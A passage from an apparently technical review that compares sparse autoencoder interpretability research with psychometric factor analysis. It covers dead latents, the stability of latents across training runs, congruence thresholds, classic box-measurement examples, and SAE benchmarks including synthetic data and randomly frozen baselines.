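*SynthSAEBench* gives the clearest evidence that a dictionary can have dead latents even when it is too narrow. Its SAEs have only a quarter as many latents as its artificial data have features. At an L0 of 15, BatchTopK SAEs and especially Matryoshka SAEs still had dead latents, despite an auxiliary loss. These can't be latents for rare features that the test missed, since even the rarest feature should occur about 500 times in a million samples. Two other designs of the same width, including the ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty, had no trouble with dead latents.

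Treating dead latents as a sign of excess width would have led to the wrong choice for ESM3. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts at least one latent could detect well.

| Width | Mean left in | Mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

With the mean left in, quadrupling the width adds only 12 concepts, and a trainer might reasonably stop at 2,048. With the mean subtracted, the smallest dictionary does better than the largest one trained with the mean left in, and widening it to 4,096 adds another 21 concepts. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* raises the same concern about reconstruction error. Width had no measurable effect on the error in its sparser SAEs, but the paper notes that this may be because training had not revived their dead latents. So dead latents can also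 create a false elbow in the curve that trainers use as a scree test.

The number of dead latents also changes with L0, and not always in the same direction. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained SAEs on embeddings (single vectors that each represent a whole text) of medical documents and search queries. With 9,216 latents, the dead share fell from 29.4% at an L0 of 64 to 4.1% at an L0 of 256. On Pythia-70M, the dead share rose over the same range, perhaps because an L0 of 256 is half the number of entries in that model's activation vectors, as in Baker and Li's SAEs. This strong dependence on how many latents may be active at once suggests that dead latents are not simply the surplus.

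Some evidence suggests that dead latents are surplus. When Bouchacourt and Brison added the auxiliary loss at an L0 of 64, the share of dead latents fell from 29.4% to 0.4%. This revived nearly 2,700 latents, but the SAE became no better at finding relevant documents. Across two values of L0 and five collections not used in training, results with the loss were clearly worse in three of ten comparisons and about the same in the other seven. The revived latents may have split features that the dictionary already represented, or captured details that don't matter for search. In *SynthSAEBench*, by contrast, an auxiliary loss adapted to the nested levels of a Matryoshka SAE reduced the number of dead latents and improved the match with the true features. A low dead count is compatible with either outcome, so it doesn't show that the data support the width.

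The hardest case for the training-failure view is Evo1, a model of genomes. Even with the mean subtracted, 73% of latents were dead at the start and about 58% after training. Just four of the 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance in its activations, so latents aligned with those four are nearly always the ones that activate. When Simon and colleagues rescaled the components to have equal variance, the dead share fell to zero, although rescaling adds no features. The dead share had therefore reflected how unequal the variances were. A wide dictionary could still be unjustified for such data, but that depends on whether the small components contain anything worth a latent, which the dead share doesn't measure.

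### Weak factors and improper solutions

Psychometricians commonly require a factor to have at least three variables with salient loadings, since two are too few to determine their separate loadings. But a factor with only two tests may still be real, because the battery may happen to contain only two tests of that ability, just as a sample of text may contain little of the subject that a latent represents.

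By convention, the cutoff for "salient" is usually 0.30 or 0.40. With 100 people, the standard error of a loading is often about 0.1, so loadings of 0.38 and 0.42 are practically indistinguishable, yet under a 0.40 cutoff a factor may be kept with one and dropped with the other. Edward Guadagnoli and Wayne Velicer showed in 1988 that a fixed minimum is too crude. In their simulations, four loadings above 0.60 made a component reliable at any sample size, while a component with loadings of about 0.40 needed around ten of them and at least 150 people.

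A more dramatic symptom is the improper solution, or Heywood case, in which a unique variance is negative. Suppose vocabulary correlates at 0.56 with reading comprehension and 0.48 with sentence completion, but those two tests correlate at only 0.25 with each other in this sample. In a one-factor model, vocabulary's squared loading is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.25, or about 1.08. Its unique variance would then be about −0.08, which is impossible.

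Keeping too many factors can produce a variance estimate at or below zero, but so can a small sample or a model that doesn't fit. In 1978 Otto van Driel pointed out that programs hide the cause when they force every variance to be at least zero. If the analyst lets the estimate go negative, its size and standard error help to distinguish the explanations. The auxiliary loss has a similar drawback, because it keeps latents from dying during training and the trainer never learns whether they would have died because of the mean, the learning rate or a real surplus of latents.

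A dead latent is a poor counterpart to a weak factor, because a weak factor still has estimated loadings with standard errors. An analyst can report a loading of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.1 and let readers judge. A latent that never activated has roughly the decoder direction it was given at random, so that direction isn't an estimate of any feature. The auxiliary loss does move it, but only toward what the live latents fail to reconstruct. A better counterpart is a latent that is active a few dozen times, because its direction reflects a small amount of data. Lim and colleagues' minimum of 100 activations is as arbitrary as a minimum number of salient loadings, and serves much the same purpose.

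### Using the count

The number of dead latents is most useful for correcting the width. An SAE with 34 million latents, of which 12 million are alive, should be compared with others that have about 12 million live latents. Baker and Li made this correction when only 1,474 of the 8,192 latents in one of their SAEs were alive. Before comparing benchmark scores, they reduced the other SAE to its 1,474 most used latents, because having fewer live latents can by itself improve some scores.

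A high count of dead latents is a good reason to subtract the mean, lower the learning rate or try another L0 before changing the width. To get evidence about the right width, a trainer would have to make those changes, train several widths, and find that the number of live latents stops growing at about the same point each time. That result would still only show how many latents this training method can keep active, which may be more or fewer than the number of features.

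## Do the same features return when the analysis is repeated?

A count of live latents shows how many directions an SAE uses, but a second training run may use different ones. Factor analysts check a solution by repeating the analysis on other people. If a speed factor appears in one sample but not in the next, it may reflect the first sample more than mental abilities. SAE researchers usually train again on the same activations from a different random start. A large share of latents do not return in the second run, even though this seems like an easier test than using new data.

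### Comparing factors from two samples

The simplest check in factor analysis is to divide a sample at random into two halves and analyze each separately. The analyst then compares two columns of loadings with Tucker's congruence coefficient,

φ = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σᵢ aᵢ² × Σᵢ bᵢ²)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the loadings of test i on the factor in the two halves. Suppose that six tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.1, 0 and 0.1 on the verbal factor in one half, and 0.7, 0.8, 0.5, 0, 0.2 and 0.1 in the other. The coefficient is 1.43/√(1.51 × 1.43), or 0.97.

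Urbano Lorenzo-Seva and Jos ten Berge set cutoffs for the congruence coefficient by asking people who use factor analysis to judge how similar pairs of factors were. They concluded in 2006 that a coefficient of 0.85 to 0.94 means fair similarity, and that analysts can treat two factors as equal above 0.95. According to *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching*, other proposed cutoffs start at 0.80, and most are rules of thumb. Significance tests don't help much, because a coefficient below 0.80 can be significantly above chance even when the two factors are known to differ.

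One reason is that the formula doesn't subtract the average loading. For example, one factor might have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 on six tests, and another might have the same loadings in reverse. The two factors rank the tests in opposite order, yet their congruence is 0.69 because all the loadings are positive.

Rotation can also make the same solution look different. In the earlier example with four tests, the verbal factor and the general factor come from two rotations that fit the data equally well, yet their congruence is only 0.81. Analysts therefore often rotate the second solution toward the first before comparing them. This corrects for the arbitrary choice of axes, but it also makes unrelated factors look more alike.

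### Keeping the factors that replicate

In 1983 James Everett proposed replication as a rule for choosing the number of factors. The analyst extracts one factor from each half of the sample, then two, then three. At each step, the analyst computes two sets of factor scores for the same people, one with each half's scoring weights, and correlates them. The analyst keeps the largest number of factors for which every factor has a high correlation, and many researchers require at least 0.90. Everett added that when the population is mixed, analysts should compare its subpopulations as well as random halves. Random halves of a mixed sample contain the same mixture, so the same factor can appear in both halves even if it exists in none of the subpopulations.

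This rule can leave very few factors. In *Factor comparability and the advantages of multiple group factor analysis*, Everett and Entrekin studied academics' attitudes to their work and found that only the first unrotated factor was consistently comparable. They got more comparable factors by assigning the questions to groups in advance, which is closer to confirmatory analysis. *An Evaluation of the Replicable Factor Analytic Solutions Algorithm for Variable Selection* (2025) used simulations to study an algorithm that also uses replicability to choose variables.

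Personality research has tested replication on a much larger scale. In 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal reanalyzed personality ratings from eight samples, ranging from airmen to graduate students, and found the same five factors in all of them. In 2005 Robert McCrae, Antonio Terracciano and many collaborators collected ratings of almost 12,000 people from students in 50 cultures, who each rated someone they knew. The five factors found in American data clearly reappeared in most cultures and were recognizable in all.

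That result partly reflects the questionnaire, which was written to measure those five factors. Researchers who start from a language's own words for personality find fewer factors that recur. In 2010 Boele de Raad and colleagues compared 14 such sets of words from 12 languages and concluded that only extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness were fully replicable. In 2013 Michael Gurven and colleagues did not find the five factors among 632 Tsimane adults, who live by foraging and farming in Bolivia.

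The number of factors that replicate depends on how much the two analyses differ. Random halves of one sample usually agree on more factors than two languages do. Retraining an SAE on the same data changes even less, so it is a milder test than either.

### What a cosine of 0.7 means

SAE researchers usually count two latents as the same if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is the same as Tucker's coefficient, is at least 0.7. At 0.7, the directions are about 46 degrees apart. The squared cosine is the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other. At 0.7 that share is 49%, and the remaining 51% is perpendicular to the other direction. At 0.85 the angle is 32 degrees and the share is 72%, and at 0.95 they are 18 degrees and 90%.

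A cosine of 0.7 is very lenient by psychometric standards, but it is much harder to reach by chance in an SAE than in a table of loadings. Two random directions in six dimensions, like the loadings of six tests, have a cosine above 0.7 about 4% of the time. In 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 Small's activation vectors, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given direction typically has a cosine of 0.14 with it, and seldom more than 0.16. Trained directions are not spread out at random, so Lim and colleagues made a stricter comparison. They randomly rotated one of two dictionaries, which keeps the angles within it but destroys any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no latent had a match that reached 0.7.

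However, two latents can be more similar than chance would predict and still differ. A latent that points halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it would match both at a threshold of 0.7. Latents do mix features when hedging or absorption occurs, and this mixing can go undetected at a threshold of 0.7 but would be detected at 0.85.

The psychometric cutoffs still don't transfer directly. They come from people judging short tables in which every row is a named test, and nobody could judge 768 unnamed activations that way. For an SAE, it is more relevant whether the two latents activate on the same text. Lim and colleagues checked this for latents with a match in every run and found that the median correlation between activations was 0.90 for matched latents and at most 0.03 for the second-best match. In those SAEs, a threshold of 0.7 did separate the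 right counterpart from its neighbors.

### How many latents return

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize their average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same counterpart and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared by this definition, and 30% were shared on Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 latents.

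The similarities fell into a high group and a low group, so many of the latents without a counterpart were not close to having one. Adding runs reduces the share of unmatched latents only slowly. After training seven more SAEs, Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline in this share better than one that falls to zero, so some latents might remain unique however many runs one added.

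*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measures how often each latent returns across 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. A latent counts as returning in another run if that run contains a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a latent returned in about 75% of the other 95 runs, but most latents returned in either nearly all of them or almost none. The paper calls a latent stable if it returns in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it returns in at most 5%.

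Lim and colleagues used a similar rule with three runs on Pythia-70M, and required a match in both of the others.

| Study | SAE | Requirement | Latents that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents | Encoder and decoder match in one other run | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 latents | Same | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 latents, L0 of 64 | Decoder match in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
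| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 latents, L0 of 64 | Decoder match in both of two other runs | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Same, L0 of 128 | Same | 56% |
| Lim and colleagues | Same, L0 of 256 | Same | 3% |

These figures do not give a fair ranking of the models, because the first test is stricter in also requiring the encoders to match. The figure at an L0 of 256 is very low partly because of dead latents, but even among the live latents only about 16% were stable.

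### Which latents return

Latents that activate often are more likely to return. In the GPT-2 SAEs, stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Stable and unstable latents also seem to detect different things. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each latent. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. A typical unstable latent detects words that start with "Tro," while a typical stable one detects phrases such as "no longer."

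Unstable latents also matter less to the model. Removing them from the SAE did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable latents, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones to allow for their lower activity.

Unstable latents can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose found that many latents without a counterpart in the other run had good explanations. One detects abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its similarity to the latent it was paired with was only 0.10. A researcher who used only the second SAE might conclude that the model has no such feature.

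Because training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, Lim and colleagues looked for signs of stability that are visible in a single run. They found that latents in crowded regions of the dictionary tended to be more stable, measuring crowding by a latent's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. When they compared a stable latent with an unstable one, the stable latent was more crowded 82% of the time but more frequently active only 61% of the time. They had expected isolated directions to be the most stable, reasoning that every run would have to find them, while a crowded region might leave room for alternatives.

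Matched latents in the most crowded regions had the most strongly correlated activations across tokens. This is evidence that crowded latents don't match well merely because the other run is more likely to have a similar direction nearby. Perhaps crowded regions contain families of related features that are important to the model, so every run learns many latents for them. A predictor that combined crowding with five other statistics identified the more stable of two latents 87% of the time. It worked almost as well on larger Pythia models without retraining, and somewhat less well on GPT-2.

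### Choosing the width and L0 by replication

Everett's rule requires every factor to replicate, and no wide SAE in these studies comes close to meeting it. Under a weaker version, one would widen the dictionary as long as the number of stable latents keeps growing. We can apply this version to the results of Gerasimov and colleagues. The table gives the share of stable latents at three widths, with the approximate number in parentheses.

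| Layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48% (7,900) | 47% (15,400) | 43% (28,400) |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68% (11,200) | 63% (20,600) | 51% (33,400) |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51% (8,400) | 57% (18,600) | 32% (20,700) |

On GPT-2 and Gemma, the number of stable latents keeps rising steeply with width, so the rule gives no reason to stop widening the autoencoder. On Pythia, the number nearly levels off after a width of 32,768. At the largest Pythia width, 47% of latents were unstable, up from 10% at half that width. Some of these may be dead latents, whose directions are largely random, in which case the apparent limit would reflect a training problem.

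Paulo and Belrose found that the share of latents that return falls as an SAE gets wider. The results above mostly agree, although on an earlier layer of GPT-2 the stable share rose with width, from 34% to 39%. The number of returning latents can grow even as their share falls, so a falling share doesn't by itself mean that the dictionary is too wide. The number is also an imperfect guide, because two runs may split a broad feature into the same narrow pieces, and the extra latents would then return without adding anything new.

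Replication is a worse guide to choosing L0. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on GPT-2 with 16,384 latents. HierarchicalTopK, which appears in the table, trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 2.8% |
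| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 11.8% |

All three studies found that TopK SAEs become less stable as L0 rises, so tuning L0 for replication would favor a low value. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a low L0 makes latents mix correlated features. Both findings can be correct, because every run may learn the same mixture. In the earlier example of feature hedging, every successful run would find the same incorrect, tilted latent, resulting in perfect stability across seeds.

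In factor analysis, keeping too few factors can also merge verbal ability and speed into a single factor. Each half of a large sample will then give nearly the same blend.

### What more data changes

Stability also depends on how much training an SAE gets, and it can keep improving long after reconstruction has stopped improving. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. The SAEs for Gemma 2 2B were scored on how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the model's activations, where 1 is the original model's score. BatchTopK SAEs scored on average only 0.007 below the reference after 5 million tokens, and 0.002 below it after 50 million.

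The latents converged much more slowly. The table shows how many latents in the smaller runs match the same latent in the reference by both encoder and decoder, and how many of those also have encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7.

| Tokens | BatchTopK, same counterpart | BatchTopK, above 0.7 | ReLU, above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
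| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

An SAE whose training stopped when reconstruction leveled off would perform like the reference SAE but share only a small fraction of its latents. Other benchmark scores didn't show the difference either. For example, scores for automatically written explanations sometimes fell as the amount of data grew.

Unlike the SAEs in the seed experiments, the two SAEs in each of these comparisons probably started from the same random weights. The paper lists three pairs of matched latents as examples, and in two of them the latent has the same position in both dictionaries, such as number 2,782 in each. With 16,384 or more positions, this would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different. If they were the same, they account for part of the agreement, and two SAEs with different starting weights might agree less.

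More training also helps when the starting weights differ, but only up to a point. Lim and colleagues considered the latents that returned in either all or none of their other runs. Of these, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable latents on GPT-2 leveled off at about 8%.

### Why the runs disagree

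Sampling error can't directly explain the disagreement in the seed experiments, because Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every run the same tokens in the same order. It is an obvious explanation in a split-sample factor analysis, where each half contains different people. Typical unstable latents also have many examples. A latent active on 0.18% of tokens has 1.8 million examples in a billion tokens. Training on more tokens does increase agreement, but it also updates the weights more times, so some of the improvement may come from the training being closer to finished.

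Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to local optima. An SAE's loss has many low points, and the starting weights determine which one the training reaches. This is probably right, since two runs with the same data and loss can end at different solutions only if the loss has several low points or training stops early. But it doesn't explain why some latents return in every run and others almost never do.

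Gerasimov and colleagues propose a more specific explanation that resembles the rotation problem in factor analysis. The unstable latents of different runs may span the same subspace but lie along different axes within it. To test this, they took the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents and found that these captured almost as much of another run's unstable latents as of the first run's. A classifier trained to recognize unstable latents by their decoder directions in one run also worked about equally well on another.

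The same pattern occurs in factor analysis. Factors estimated from two halves of a sample can span the same space but have different axes, and rotating them toward a common target then brings them into agreement. But the unstable latents span a large subspace, which two runs could easily share without sharing much detail. Its effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions that a set of directions uses, was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500. An equal number of stable latents had an effective rank of about 620.

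The same paper also includes an artificial example with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features had their own directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the other 20 returned only about 25% of the time. This shows that features crowded into few dimensions can produce unstable latents.

It is less clear that the latents rotated within the plane. In a plane, about a quarter of all directions lie within 46 degrees of any given direction. If each run had 20 latents at random angles in the plane, nearly all of them would have matched a latent in any other run. The 25% match rate suggests that each run had far fewer latents in the plane, or that the latents pointed partly out of it.

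The data also contained more information about the 20 features than the SAEs used. Gerasimov and colleagues selected inputs on which only one unstable latent was active and subtracted the stable latents' contribution to the reconstruction. The results clustered around the true directions, which allowed them to recover the features partly, although they had to specify the number of features. Normally distributed factor scores, by contrast, contain no such information about the axes.

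Lim and colleagues' activation correlations are also evidence against free rotation as an explanation for the stable latents. If a match were only a nearby direction in a shared subspace, it would not activate on the same tokens so reliably. Gerasimov and colleagues say their mechanism may not account for every unstable latent. The evidence fits a combination of the two explanations, in which different runs reach solutions that differ mostly in a region where the choice of directions has little effect on the loss.

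### Making the runs agree

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Xiangchen Song, Aashiq Muhamed and colleagues matched the latents of two runs one to one and reported the average similarity. With suitable design choices, TopK SAEs on language-model activations reached 0.80. On artificial data, SAEs that agreed more with each other also matched the true features better.

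This result is compatible with the figures of 30% and 42%, though it sounds much more encouraging. An average of 0.80 could mean that 60% of latents have a similarity of 0.98 and the other 40% have 0.53. Lim and colleagues report a similar average, 0.79, for the closest matches in their Pythia-70M SAEs, where about a third of the latents were not stable.

Changing the loss is one way to increase agreement. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. The share of live latents that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict test rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also killed about 90% of the latents, leaving about 1,700 of 16,384 at an L0 of 40. The number of shared latents therefore rose only from at most about 330 to about 600.

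Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works mostly by finding a more suitable dictionary size. If so, an ordinary SAE with 1,700 latents should be about as stable, but they did not train one. They also found that the surviving latents were better for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. Among latents with a usable explanation, 13% of steering attempts succeeded with the penalty and 6% without it.

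Stability was also surprisingly low without the penalty. Fewer than 10% of their latents had a decoder match above 0.7, whereas Lim and colleagues had found 64% stable on the same layer of the same model. The SAEs differed in width and training details. Such differences can change stability this much, so a stability figure from one SAE is a poor guide to another's, even for the same layer.

A second approach replaces the encoder. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) solves a separate sparse-coding problem for each input throughout training, instead of computing the code with a single matrix multiplication. It also discourages latents that are active together from having similar directions. The method made the dictionaries and codes more consistent in several language and vision models. This fits Nelson and colleagues' observation that dictionary-learning algorithms, unlike SAEs, often have identifiable solutions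 in theory and in practice.

Pooling latents from several runs doesn't require changing the loss. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, the combined SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. It was slightly better at detecting concepts and had better explanations, but did slightly worse on two tests that involve removing latents. Some of its latents became less reproducible during the further training, which suggests that unstable directions help reconstruction a little. The method's main drawback is having to train every SAE in the pool.

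### New starts and new samples

Two factor analyses of the same data with the same method usually give the same result, so psychometricians rarely need to check whether the starting values matter. Their replication studies test whether the same factors return in a new sample of people. SAE studies mostly repeat the training on the same data with a different random start. This isolates the effect of the random start but doesn't show whether the stable latents would return with different text. Lim and colleagues point out that the fixed order of the data probably made their runs easier to match.

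Starting SAEs from the same random seed can also make them look more alike. Paulo and Belrose report that members of the *Gemma Scope* team told them every SAE in that collection started from the same seed. They warn that an earlier study's success in matching latents across neighboring layers of Gemma 2 probably depended on the shared seed.

An equivalent of the psychometric test would be to train two SAEs on separate samples of text, each with its own random start. Following Everett's advice about mixed populations, a researcher could also compare an SAE trained on web pages with one trained on computer code. Some latents should fail to return in that comparison because the texts differ. We would not expect a latent for Python indentation in an SAE trained on novels, just as we would not expect an arithmetic factor in a battery without arithmetic tests.

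*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends that researchers report stability across seeds along with reconstruction loss. It also points out that if two SAE designs differ by less than two runs of the same design with different seeds, the comparison doesn't show that either design is better. Many comparisons don't account for this variation between seeds.

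## Do extracted features pass tests that random ones fail?

A latent that appears in every training run, or a factor that appears in every sample, may still be the same error each time. An analyst can check for this by running the method on data whose structure is known. When the structure is unknown, the analyst can instead compare the components with random ones, which should do much worse on any useful test.

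### Boxes with known dimensions

Thurstone tested factor analysis on boxes, because everyone agrees that a box has three dimensions. He took 20 boxes and calculated 20 variables from the length, width and height of each. Some variables, such as the square or the logarithm of the length, depended on one dimension, and others combined two or three. Their correlations gave three factors. None of these matched a dimension of the boxes at first, but each did after he rotated them to simple structure.

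The conditions were favorable because each dimension had several variables to itself. But *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (Browne, 2001) uses a 26-variable version of the box data in discussing complex loadings, which standard rotation methods handle poorly. According to teaching slides from the Personality Project, a researcher named Overall measured the books in his office and also found three factors, but simple structure suggested textbooks (big and thick), art books (closer to square) and novels (thin) instead of the three dimensions.

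*Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis* (Armstrong, 1967) uses a fictional study of metal boxes to show how factor analysis can mislead. The analyst, Tom Swift, knows nothing about geometry or metallurgy. He receives 63 boxes, seven from each of nine metals, and his staff measure 11 properties. Five (thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound) determine the other six, such as volume and weight. Swift then extracts principal components, applies Kaiser's rule, rotates the components while keeping them uncorrelated, and interprets only loadings above 0.70.

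Swift gets three components that explain 90.7% of the variance and calls them compactness, intensity and shortness. Compactness combines thickness, volume, surface area, width, weight and edge length, and he has trouble making sense of it. When his staff add nine more properties, such as hardness and boiling point, he gets five components that explain almost 90% of the variance. He names these impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length. Armstrong concludes that an analyst who has not stated a theory in advance cannot evaluate such results.

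Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, replied that Swift had simply used bad methods. They list six faults:

- He used principal components instead of the common factor model.
- He relied on Kaiser's rule.
- He forced the components to be uncorrelated.
- He ignored loadings below an arbitrary cutoff.
- He had only one measure of cost.
- He included variables, such as volume, that are products of the dimensions, although the model allows only weighted sums.

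The third fault was serious because Armstrong required every box to be at least as wide as it was thick and at least as long as it was wide. When Preacher and MacCallum generated 10,000 boxes the same way, thickness and width correlated at 0.60.

Armstrong's data were unavailable, so they reanalyzed correlations that Ledyard Tucker had generated in a similar way. The scree test and parallel analysis both indicated four factors. After oblique rotation, the factors matched thickness, width, length, and a combination of density and cost per pound. The combination fairly describes the sample, since gold is both the densest and the most expensive of the nine metals. No method could reliably separate the two properties with so few metals and one measure of cost.

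Preacher and MacCallum are right that Armstrong's methods were poor, but most of the improvement came from keeping a fourth component. Armstrong reported that rotating four components separated thickness, length and width, even with the other faults in place. In Tucker's correlations, the first three components explain 90% of the variance and the fourth adds only 5 percentage points, so explained variance alone barely distinguishes a misleading description from a nearly correct one.

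### What SAE evaluations measure

Nobody knows a language model's dimensions the way we know a box's, so SAE researchers rely on indirect tests. SAEBench, the collection by Karvonen and colleagues, includes these five:

- Reconstruction covers explained variance and the quality of the language model's predictions from the reconstructed activations.
- Automated interpretation uses one language model to describe a latent from the passages that activate it most, and another to predict from the description which other passages activate it.
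- Sparse probing picks the latent whose activation differs most between, say, positive and negative reviews, and measures how well a simple classifier can tell the reviews apart from that latent alone.
- Absorption tests look for gaps in a latent, as when the one for words that begin with S misses "short."
- Causal editing changes what the language model believes about something. For example, the experimenter gives some latents on the word "Paris" the values they have on "Tokyo." A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The score is the average of how often the target changes and how often everything else stays the same.

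Interpretation and probing use only the latents' activations, which come from the encoder. Reconstruction and editing also depend on the decoder directions. Scores on any of these tests are hard to judge without knowing how an SAE that had learned little or nothing would score.

### Synthetic data with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an SAE version of the box problem. They gave 3,200 features random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 features present at a time. They then trained four SAE designs with the correct width and L0.

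In the simpler version, every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, yet explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only three of the 3,200 features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on active latents allows fewer alternative solutions.

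In the more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three per million. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. As with Swift's boxes, the components explained a respectable share of the variance even though most of them were wrong. Explained variance also didn't distinguish TopK from the designs that recovered far fewer features.

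The SAEs recovered almost only the most common features, which explains much of this result. The logarithms of the feature frequencies were spread evenly, so the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for about 99%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct well while missing thousands of rare features. That would be acceptable for many purposes, but someone who monitors a model for rare and dangerous behavior needs the features that add least to explained variance.

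The test is also unusually hard, because 20 features present at once in 100 dimensions interfere strongly with one another. Suppose we measure each feature by projecting the data onto its direction, scaled so that a typical present feature contributes 1. Interference from the others then has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so at least 50 of the 3,180 absent features will look as strong as a typical present one. An encoder that uses one matrix multiplication has to pick out the present features despite this interference. TopK's near-perfect score shows that the directions were still learnable, but the other designs might fail less badly in a less crowded space.

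*SynthSAEBench* is less crowded, with an average of 34 features present in 768 dimensions. By the same calculation, interference is only about a fifth as strong as a typical feature, and absent features are almost never mistaken for present ones. The data are also more realistic in other ways. About two-thirds of the 16,384 features belong to 128 family trees, in which a specific feature can be present only with its parent and only one child of each parent can be present at a time. The benchmark also makes features correlate, by means of a formula that any psychometrician would recognize:

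g = Fε + √δ ⊙ η

Here ε holds 25 random factor scores, F is a table of loadings with a row for each of the 16,384 features, and the last term is a random part unique to each feature (⊙ means entries are multiplied one by one). A feature becomes a candidate to be present when its entry in g exceeds a threshold, and the family trees then rule out some candidates. So the common factor model determines which features tend to occur together in the benchmark.

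Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the benchmark as a minimum requirement. Its activations are constructed as sums of feature directions, as the theory behind SAEs assumes, so an SAE that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real language model. None of the designs they tried was perfect. The benchmark also reproduces several findings from real models, including those about Matryoshka SAEs, so its other results are more likely to carry over.

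When Korznikov and colleagues trained their four designs on this benchmark, TopK again matched the true features best. Its average similarity was 0.64 at an L0 of 20 and 0.83 at an L0 of 100, while the other designs scored between 0.31 and 0.50. The Matryoshka SAE came last at both L0 values, although it came first in the benchmark's own paper, which did not test plain TopK. The two studies used different training settings and different measures of similarity, so it is still unclear from synthetic data which design is best.

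### SAEs with random parts

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. The frozen-decoder version keeps its random initial decoder directions, so only the encoder learns. The frozen-encoder version keeps its random encoder directions, so chance largely determines which inputs activate each latent, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn. The soft-frozen-decoder version can adjust its decoder directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. If the usual scores are good evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful latents, an ordinary SAE should score much higher than all three.

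The table shows scores for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on 500 million tokens from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each score is an average of three runs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
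| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

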